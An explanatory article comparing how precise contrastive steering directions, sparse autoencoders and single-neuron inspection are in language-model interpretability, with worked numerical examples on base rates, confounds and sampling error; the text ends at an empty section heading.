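# How Precise Are Interpretability Methods? Contrastive Directions, Sparse Autoencoders and Single Neurons Compared

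## What the three methods look at, and what "precise" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers design the training procedure, but training produces billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can simply read off from them why the model gives one continuation and not another. Interpretability research studies the inside of the network to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the goal of mechanistic interpretability as characterising how a model computes its output, whereas behavioural testing only records which outputs follow which inputs. Much of this work is a search for what inside the model corresponds to a given concept, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have three main ways to search. They compare the model's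 internal state on contrasting prompts, train a second, smaller network (a sparse autoencoder) to split that state into parts, or inspect the model's own units one at a time. People often claim that one of these methods is more precise than another, but they use "precise" for at least four different properties.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the list it receives. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework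 for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that every layer reads from and writes to.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. It usually comes from the residual stream, where it has hundreds of entries, called hidden dimensions, in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Activation vectors can also come from inside an MLP block. The block multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (for example, one that turns negative numbers into zero). A second matrix projects the result back to the residual stream. An MLP neuron is one entry in the longer list, after the nonlinear function is applied.

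The difference between a neuron and a hidden dimension matters because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives us a reason to expect a single neuron to represent something. No such function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream. One could rotate all of them, rotate the matrices that read and write them to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect the 500th hidden dimension to represent anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves "neuron" for units with their own nonlinearity. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses "neurons" for the plain dimensions of a hidden vector, so results about neurons in two papers may concern different objects.

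### Concepts as directions

An activation vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Under this hypothesis, the concept is more strongly present the further the point lies along the direction, and moving the point along it should change the output accordingly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens a model's processing of each input to adjusting sliders along many directions at once.

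Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which models represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some of them that way. Counterexamples to the strong version include GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, which arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute but also hard to use, because evidence about one concept in one model is a poor guide to other concepts or models. The result can also depend on how the concept is defined. Simple linear classifiers trained on a model that plays the board game Othello were 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at identifying whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues conclude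 that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept's definition and the test data. The same caution applies to comparisons of methods, which rest mostly on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a language model plausibly tracks far more than a thousand concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that networks store more features (properties of the input that a network represents) than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular, which they call superposition. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Because these directions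 overlap slightly, an active feature adds a faint false signal to readings along the directions that overlap with its own. This interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few are active together.

Their demonstration used a tiny network that had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is active, at strength 1, readings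 along the three directions give 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the true strengths exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel to the zero vector, which is also the network's state when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so a single neuron will respond to several unrelated things, which makes it polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

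Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues take two features on two perpendicular neuron axes and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features still do not overlap, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. Bricken and colleagues show that training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and four equally common contexts each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, three tokens remain equally likely in the others, and the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, two tokens remain equally likely in every context, and the error falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language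 models as a hypothesis. This matters for the choice of method. If neurons were polysemantic only because of a rotation, researchers would only need to find the right axes, whereas superposition calls for a list of directions longer than the number of dimensions.

### The three methods

To use contrastive prompts, a researcher first chooses a concept and assembles two sets of texts meant to differ only in whether they contain it. The researcher then runs the model on both sets and subtracts the average activation vector of one from that of the other. The result is a single direction, called the difference in means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use this direction for both detection and steering in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of such methods. To detect the concept in a new text, they measure how far the text's activation vectors point along the direction. To steer the model, they add the direction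 to its activations while it writes. The method needs little data (144 examples for each concept in their main experiments), but the direction also reflects any other differences between the two sets.

Single-neuron inspection studies units the model already has, so there is nothing to train and no doubt that they exist. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages that most activate one MLP neuron, and tries to name what they have in common. A stricter test then sets the neuron to zero or to a high value and checks whether the output changes in a way that fits the name. However, a single name may not cover everything the neuron responds to.

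A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the vector from the nonzero entries. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active entries, in the hope that each entry will come to stand for one thing. Each entry is an SAE feature, with an encoder that determines when it is active and a decoder direction that it contributes to the rebuilt vector. No concepts are named in advance. People or another language model label the features afterwards, with no answer key to check the result against. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 MLP neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

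The methods can also be combined. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses contrasting texts to find the SAE features that are most over-represented in one set. It then builds a steering direction from those features' decoder directions because, according to the paper, such a direction should be "less entangled with unrelated attributes" than a difference in means.

### Detection precision, and why the base rate matters

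That reason is about side effects, which is only one thing "precise" can mean. In reading a model, detection precision is how often the concept is present when the method flags it. In intervening on a model, selectivity is whether changing the direction, feature or neuron affects the target and leaves everything else alone. Compactness is how few units the method needs, and repeatability is whether a second run gives the same answer. Only detection precision has a standard definition from outside the field.

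A detector's precision is the share of its positive calls that are correct. Its recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The two usually trade off, because a stricter threshold removes false alarms but also misses more real cases. Shu and colleagues report that, when labelling SAE features, trimming each example text to the words that keep the feature active increases the number of relevant examples found but lowers precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

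Precision also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose we run a detector on two collections of 10,000 texts, and it catches 90% of true cases and wrongly fires on 5% of other texts.

| | Half the texts contain the concept | 1% of the texts contain the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the concept | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct detections | 4,500 | 90 |
| Texts without the concept | 5,000 | 9,900 |
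| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but in the second it has so many more chances to raise a false alarm that five of every six alarms are false. Raising precision to even 50% there, with recall unchanged, would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not reflect this effect. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The number of positives and negatives in the collection makes no difference, because AUROC compares one of each at a time. For the detector in the table, AUROC is 0.925 in both columns, counting ties as half. A high AUROC on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of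 how many alarms would be false in ordinary text, where most concepts are rare.

False alarms also depend on which negatives the test includes. A detector for river banks may rarely flag random texts but often flag texts about lending. Wu and colleagues add such "hard negatives" to their detection test, using texts that contain a related word in a different sense.

Bricken and colleagues studied an SAE feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. At that base rate, 81% precision means the feature fires roughly 3,300 times as often on an Arabic-script token as on any other. On a test set that was half Arabic, its precision would have been above 99.9%, making it hard to distinguish from far worse detectors. Precision also depends on the threshold, rising from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where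 its activation exceeds 5. Recall is weaker. The feature misses some Arabic tokens, including examples of the prefix "al-", on which a different Arabic feature fires.

Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what the 81% figure measures, which can cause some confusion. In medical statistics, specificity is the share of negatives that a test correctly identifies as negative, which is 95% for the detector in the table at any base rate. Barez and colleagues use the word to mean selectivity.

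### Selectivity, compactness and repeatability

A method can detect a concept perfectly and still be imprecise at changing it. Suppose that a model represents French text and political speech along two directions that overlap slightly, so that one unit along either also registers as 0.2 units along the other. French texts typically score 5 along the French direction. An English political speech scores 5 along the political direction and therefore 1 along the French one. A detector with a threshold of 3 flags the French texts but not the English speeches, so its precision is 100%. Now a researcher wants the model to answer an English question about cooking in French, finds that small doses do nothing, and adds 20 units of the French direction. That also adds 4 units along the political direction, nearly as much as a real political speech has. The answer comes out in French but sounds like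 a political speech. The threshold kept the overlap from affecting detection, but the large dose magnified its effect on the output. The intervention is still as compact as possible, since it uses a single direction. A small adjustment to 300 neurons might have changed only the language, which would be selective but not at all compact.

Barez and colleagues measure selectivity by dividing an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. The score depends on which controls the researcher thinks to include. It also doesn't reflect strength, so an intervention that barely changes the target and changes nothing else scores a perfect 1. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) instead looks for side effects inside the model. It measures how widely and how strongly steering one SAE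 feature disturbs the others, and whether the effect has the same direction in different contexts.

Detection and intervention also support different claims. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest two are that the information is present in the activations and that a given kind of decoder can read it out. The fifth is that an intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires correct predictions about cases not used to build the account. Even a detector with perfect precision cannot establish a claim above the second level, because the model may never use the information the detector reads.

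Compactness comes up mostly in work on circuits, the sets of model parts and connections that together carry out a task. Mueller and colleagues say their benchmark favours methods that "precisely and concisely" recover the relevant causal parts. For circuits, they test how much of the model's behaviour a method's circuit reproduces at sizes from 0.1% of the connections upward, so a method does well if small circuits are enough to reproduce that behaviour. Researchers could compute precision and recall over model parts instead of texts if they knew the true circuit, but they almost never know it. Mueller and colleagues had to train a model with a known circuit built in to make such a comparison.

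How compact a method's result looks depends on what is counted as a unit, and each method has an advantage when the count uses its own units. The Arabic feature is a single entry in the SAE's dictionary, but its direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons. A difference in means is one direction by construction, however many hidden dimensions it involves.

The three methods differ in how repeatable their results are. A neuron stays the same as long as the model does not change, although two people may name it differently. The same prompts always give the same difference in means, but new prompts for the same concept can give a different one. SAEs vary more because their training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and varied only the random seed. For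 an SAE with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the list of features that the model uses.

Features for clear-cut concepts can recur much more consistently than that average. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different seed and a new SAE on it, they found an Arabic feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original, though they chose this example because it was easy to analyse. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the gap. The features that recur across seeds carry most of the signal that matters for reconstructing the activations and for the model's predictions. Those that don't recur have little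 effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, however, these unstable features reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, which each run divides along different directions. A claim that one particular unstable feature is the concept would therefore still fail to replicate.

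## How contrastive prompt pairs give a direction

A difference in means depends on which texts the researcher contrasts and at which token and layer they record activations.

### From pairs to a direction

Suppose the concept is grammatical number. The researcher writes pairs of prompts such as "The dog near the gate" and "The dogs near the gate", which differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural. For large sets, researchers often have a language model write the prompts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied steering along a single direction. For each concept, it used GPT-5 to write five pairs of prompts and combined each pair with 100 questions, giving 500 contrasts.

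The researcher then chooses a token at which to compare the activations. At the noun, the two activation vectors would differ largely because "dog" and "dogs" are different words. At "gate", which is the same word in both prompts, any difference must come from information the model has carried over from earlier in the sentence. The researcher can also let the model write a response and average the activations over its tokens. Robertson and colleagues found that steering worked better with these averages, but that activations from the end of the prompt gave a clearer indication of which layers to use.

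Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose the token and layer by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. At one token and one layer at a time, they replaced the activation vector with the one from the same sentence about Toronto, and recorded where this pushed the model's answer towards "true". One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement, so they used the activations at the full stop, at layer 15. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a simpler approach. They tried every layer on validation data and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

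Write hᵢ⁺ for the activation vector that the researcher records from the prompt with the concept in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ for the one from the other prompt. With N pairs, the direction is

d = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the two sets. The second equality means that it makes no difference to d which prompt goes with which, so shuffling the negative prompts would give exactly the same direction. Writing in pairs is still useful, because it gives both sets the same topics, lengths and phrasing, and because the researcher can then inspect the differences one by one.

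Dividing d by its length gives v = d/‖d‖, a direction of length 1, which makes scores and doses easier to compare across concepts. Robertson and colleagues also recommend scaling each pair's difference to length 1 before averaging, so that a few pairs with large differences don't dominate the average.

To detect the concept in a new text, the researcher projects its activation vector h on the direction, measuring from the midpoint m between the two averages:

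score(h) = v · (h − m)

A positive score means the text's activation is on the concept's side of the midpoint. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, rescales the score to κ = 2 d · (h − m)/‖d‖², which equals −1 at the average activation for the negative prompts and +1 at the average for the positive ones.

Steering with strength λ turns an activation vector h into

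h′ = h + λd

With λ = 1, this moves the average negative prompt exactly onto the average positive one. A negative λ pushes the other way.

### What averaging cancels and what it keeps

A small example shows what the subtraction does. Each activation vector has three numbers, which measure sentiment, topic and the use of exclamation marks, in that order. The positive review ends with an exclamation mark in the first two pairs of reviews, and the negative review does in the last two.

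| Pair | Positive review | Negative review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | (1, 3, 1) | (−1, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Restaurant | (1, −2, 1) | (−1, −2, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Film, marks reversed | (1, 3, 0) | (−1, 3, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Restaurant, marks reversed | (1, −2, 0) | (−1, −2, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |

Topic cancels in every pair because both reviews are about the same thing. Exclamation marks do not cancel in the first two pairs. They are a confound, a property that varies along with the label. Those two pairs alone give d = (2, 0, 1), whereas the true sentiment axis is (1, 0, 0). The usual measure of agreement between directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here the cosine is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

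Steering with this d adds one unit of exclamation marks for every two units of sentiment. It also makes a detector less accurate, because a neutral text with 2 units of exclamation marks gets the same score as a positive text with none. More pairs of the same kind would not help, since a million differences of (2, 0, 1) still average to (2, 0, 1). Adding the reversed pairs does help, and all four together average to (2, 0, 0). The two kinds of pairs have to be equally common, because with three ordinary pairs for every reversed one, the average is (2, 0, 0.5) and the cosine is 0.97. Reversed pairs can also only correct for confounds that the researcher has thought of.

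Marks and Tegmark tried this with real activations. In statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the true ones tend to pair closely associated names. Inserting "not" reverses this relation, since "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but pairs the same names. They computed directions with and without the negated statements and used them to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true with the same confidence as true ones. Adding the negated statements raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85.

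The same remedy failed on statements comparing two numbers. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, although the resulting direction classified the vocabulary statements more accurately. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising. One possible reason is that this model separates true from false in the two sets along nearly opposite directions, so averaging them may cancel much of the useful signal.

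### The first principal component

Some researchers replace the average with the first principal component of the pair differences, the direction w of length 1 that makes Σ (w · δᵢ)² as large as possible, where δᵢ is the difference for pair i. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for directions in vision models, includes a version that first scales every difference to length 1. Reversing the sign of a difference does not change w, so the researcher need not know which member of each pair has the concept. For the same reason, the method does not determine the sign of w, and the researcher has to find out afterwards which end means more of the concept.

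If all the pair differences agree, the first principal component and the average point the same way. When the pairs are badly matched, the two can be perpendicular. Suppose the writer didn't control for topic, and half the differences are (2, 3, 0) and half are (2, −3, 0). The average is (2, 0, 0), which is pure sentiment. But each pair contributes 4 to the sum of squares along the sentiment axis and 9 along the topic axis, so the first principal component is pure topic. Scaling the differences to length 1 doesn't change this. Standard principal component analysis is worse because it first subtracts the average, which leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, −3, 0), with nothing along the sentiment axis.

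### Why the best classifier can point elsewhere

A logistic probe is a linear classifier that estimates the probability that a text contains the concept as σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predicted labels fit the true ones as well as possible, and researchers often take w as the concept's direction. Marks and Tegmark explain why using w this way can go wrong even without a confound.

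The difference in means can match a concept's direction exactly and still detect the concept poorly. This can happen when a second feature varies independently of the concept and its direction overlaps with the concept's. Suppose activation vectors have two numbers, with sentiment along (1, 0) at strength 1 or −1 and formality along (0.6, 0.8) at strength 2 or −2, and all four combinations are equally common. The positive texts are at (2.2, 1.6) and (−0.2, −1.6), and the negative texts are at (0.2, 1.6) and (−2.2, −1.6). The difference in means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the sentiment direction. But formality also shifts texts along that direction, so one positive text falls below the midpoint and one negative text falls above it, and a detector that splits there misclassifies half the texts.

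The probe avoids this. With fully separable data, logistic regression converges on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which here has the direction (0.8, −0.6). This direction is perpendicular to formality, so it scores both positive texts at 0.8 and both negative ones at −0.8, and classifies all four correctly. But it equals 1.25 units of sentiment minus 0.75 units of formality, so steering with it makes a text more positive and less formal. Steering with the difference in means, which got half the texts wrong, changes only sentiment.

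Linear discriminant analysis shows how the two directions differ. Its direction is Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ turns the direction away from dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds this direction too. They therefore use Σ⁻¹d to classify texts like those they trained on, and d to intervene. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead groups the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin, with the difference in means as "geometry-oriented" methods, and calls logistic regression "statistics-based". Since logistic regression finds the same boundary as the support vector machine when the classes separate fully, the more useful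 division here is between the classifiers and the difference in means.

Haufe and colleagues made the general point in 2014 that a classifier's weights extract a signal from its surroundings and need not resemble the signal itself. Their remedy, as Zaigrajew and colleagues restate it, is to use Cov(h, y)/Var(y) instead, which is the covariance of the activations h with the label y (1 or 0), divided by the variance of y. This ratio equals the difference in means, d, because if a share p of the texts contains the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)d and the variance is p(1 − p). Another method in the benchmark subtracts the average activations of all texts from those of the positive texts. This gives (1 − p)d, which has the same direction as d but is shorter.

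In a 2023 blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gave another reason to use the difference in means, d, arguing that it is the safest vector to add when editing activations. Later parts of the model may score the concept as w · x, where x is the activation vector and w is a set of weights the researcher doesn't know. The argument assumes only that this score is higher, on average, for texts with the concept. The average gap in scores is w · d, so w · d must be positive, and adding d raises the score whatever w is. Any direction other than a positive multiple of d lacks this guarantee, because for some w that satisfies the assumption, adding it would leave the score unchanged or lower it.

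A follow-up post by EleutherAI extends the result to erasing a concept. Subtracting d × (y − p) from each text's activation vector makes the averages of the two classes equal, so a linear classifier can no longer use the activations to tell the classes apart.

The guarantee holds only for linear readings, and only for the texts used to compute d. If positive reviews come with exclamation marks, a reading of exclamation marks also satisfies the assumption, and d raises it too. Distributed alignment search instead trains a direction directly on the results of interventions.

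Marks and Tegmark's measurements agree with the theory, more clearly in the smaller model. In LLaMA-2-13B, they trained a logistic probe on the statements about cities and used it to make the model treat false statements as true. The probe had an effect of only 0.13, against 0.77 for the difference in means, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B, the effects were closer, at 0.55 for the probe and 0.58 for the difference in means. In the opposite test on that model, making it treat true statements as false, the probe did better (0.99 against 0.89).

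### How many prompts are enough

Even perfectly matched prompts leave random error in d. A simple model gives a rough idea of its size. Let every activation vector be its class average plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,304 hidden dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Averaging n prompts reduces the noise variance to 1/n in each dimension, and subtracting one average from the other adds two such variances. Over all dimensions, the error has a length of about

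√(2,304 × 2/n)

The error has length 8 with 72 prompts a side, as in Wu and colleagues' main experiments (144 examples per concept), and length 2 with 1,152 a side. Whether an error of a given length matters depends on the length of the true difference. A random error in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is approximately L/√(L² + e²), where L is the length of the true difference and e is the length of the error.

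| True length of d | Cosine, 72 prompts a side | Cosine, 1,152 prompts a side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A low cosine harms steering more than detection. With a true length of 8 and 72 prompts a side, the gap between the classes along the estimated direction falls from 8 standard deviations to 5.7, which still leaves almost no overlap. In steering, however, every dose contains as much random displacement as signal. That displacement is spread across many directions, so its component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically about 0.17. But a confound is concentrated on one meaningful property, and adding prompts does not shrink it.

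This noise model is an idealisation. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and their dimensions are correlated, so the error may be concentrated in a few meaningful directions. Matched pairs also share much of their variation, which cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. The practical way to estimate the error is to resample the pairs. Braun did this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, drawing random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and comparing each subset's direction with the direction from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate the precision, because each subset was part of the 500 pairs it was compared with.

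### When contrastive directions work

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured the effect on individual inputs, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a chat model's opinions and personality. In each question, one answer showed the trait under study and the other did not. The researchers added the direction with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and tracked how strongly the model favoured the trait's answer over the other. On several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half the inputs.

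The answer format caused part of the trouble. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the trait's answer, so that the direction would not encode "A" against "B". Even so, some behaviours were easier to steer when the trait's answer was "B" and others when it was "A". Averaging over balanced letters can cancel a confound only if it adds a constant to the activations. If the pair differences are (2, 0, 0) when the answer is "A" and (0, 2, 0) when it is "B", the balanced average is (1, 1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either.

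Tan and colleagues also tested the directions after adding new instructions to the prompts. Steering was weaker on average, but behaviours that steered well with the original prompts tended to steer well with the changed ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). The two models also largely agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, with a correlation of 0.77, so Tan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the data and not to the model.

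In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built directions for the same 36 behaviours as Braun's thesis. They used seven types of prompt, which combined instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer in different ways. Every type worked on average and none was clearly best, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of test inputs (3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour). Directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore steer about equally well, so successful steering does not show that a researcher has found the one direction for a concept. Some of the disagreement between directions comes from where the activations are recorded. When the prompt includes a filled-in answer, they are recorded at the answer itself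 rather than at the point where the model is about to answer.

Braun and colleagues then looked for properties of the training data that predict how well a direction works. One is agreement, the average cosine between the individual pair differences and d. The other is separability, the distance between the two classes along d divided by their typical spread. Steering was stronger and more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement and separability. This evidence comes from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions. Low agreement may mean that the concept has no consistent direction, or only that single prompts are noisy. In the noise model above, a single pair difference has noise of length 68, so even a perfectly consistent concept with a true length of 8 would have an average cosine of only about 0.12.

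Robertson and colleagues argue that many failures come from a poor search. Most studies fix the layer and steering strength in advance, but the best layer varies by concept. They measured agreement among the pair differences at every layer, for 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and then searched for the best layer and strength only among the 15 layers with the highest agreement. The average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result fell from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best score hardly changed. Restricting the search lowered the score noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points on a 100-point scale in the worst case.

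For concepts that remained difficult, they propose a measure called granularity. It is the average cosine between pair differences that share a question, divided by the average over all pair differences. A value near 1 means that the direction is as stable across questions as within them. A high value means that different prompts give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question, as might happen if "positive" meant one thing in film reviews and another in medical results. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46. Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those scores, so it is more useful for warning that a concept may be difficult than for predicting its score.

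Agreement among activations does not show whether the model will act on the direction. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) predicted this with the logit lens, which scores possible next words by applying the model's final scoring matrix to an activation vector from a middle layer. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the correct next word already scores highest. Across 24 simple two-way concepts and five models, its highest value at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards Paris at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same steering at layer 13 had no effect.

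A logistic probe classified Billa's concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. The early layers contained information that a classifier could detect, but not yet in a form that affected the model's next word.

The high correlations are partly due to concepts that the lens never detects and that never steer either. Without those concepts, the correlation drops to about 0.5 on Gemma 2 2B and another small model, but stays above 0.8 on three other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. All the tests also concern a single next word, which is exactly what the lens measures, so the results may differ for a concept such as sentiment, which shows up in many different words. Some of the directions were also based on very few examples, with three target prompts for one family of concepts and four for another.

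### Checking a direction for confounds

Researchers can check a direction by building it from some sentence templates and testing it on others. A direction for grammatical number built from "The dogs near the gate" should also detect the plural in "Nobody had fed those horses". In a demanding version of this check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements and tested them on Spanish vocabulary statements. The probes were more than 95% accurate in the 13B and 70B models, whichever method produced them. Testing on new templates won't reveal a confound that all the templates share.

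A stricter check uses test texts in which the suspected confound is strong and points the opposite way from the concept. With the flawed direction (2, 0, 1) from the example of the reviews, a calm positive review still outscores a negative one with a single exclamation mark, by 2 to −1 before scaling. A negative review with 5 units of exclamation marks scores 3 and comes out ahead. Marks and Tegmark suspected that their truth directions might track how probable a text is, so they trained probes on likely and unlikely text that contained no factual claims. These probes did well on the vocabulary statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some sets in which true statements tend to be improbable. A truth direction should do well on both kinds of set.

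However, when used for steering, the difference in means from that same likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on the vocabulary statements in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 for the direction from statements about cities. When truth and likelihood go together in the test data, a strong steering effect doesn't show which one the direction represents.

Researchers can also write two separate sets of pairs and compare the directions they give. Comparing two halves of one set is a weaker test because both halves contain the same confounds, so it measures only sampling error. Braun and colleagues found that, with 200 or more pairs, resampling the same type of prompt gave cosines above 0.99, while changing the type gave 0.07 to 0.86. Researchers still need to compare halves as a baseline. In the noise model, if the true difference had length 8, the directions from two unconfounded sets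 would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with 72 prompts a side, and about 0.94 with 1,152 a side. Disagreement between separately written sets therefore suggests a confound, or a concept that changes with context, only when it exceeds the disagreement between the halves.

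## How single neurons are inspected and labelled

Neuron inspection usually starts from a unit the model already has, whereas a contrastive direction starts from a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher tries to work out what the unit responds to, so the main risk is mislabelling it.

### Why researchers inspect MLP neurons and not hidden dimensions

MLP neurons are worth naming one by one because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Suppose a block has two neurons and its function turns negative numbers into zero, so an input of (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. The neurons' axes form what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more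 likely to line up with them. The residual stream has no privileged basis, apart from side effects of training, and neither does the MLP block's output once the second matrix has mixed the neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that reproducing Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs took about a hundred times fewer MLP neurons than coordinates of the MLP output.

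Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 use a gated MLP block, in which each neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through the nonlinear function. The neuron axes still matter because the block multiplies entry by entry. But a neuron can take large negative values, so a researcher who collects only its highest activations misses the inputs that produce them.

The "contrastive neurons" in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) are hidden dimensions in this sense, because they are coordinates of the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

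### Writing a label and scoring it

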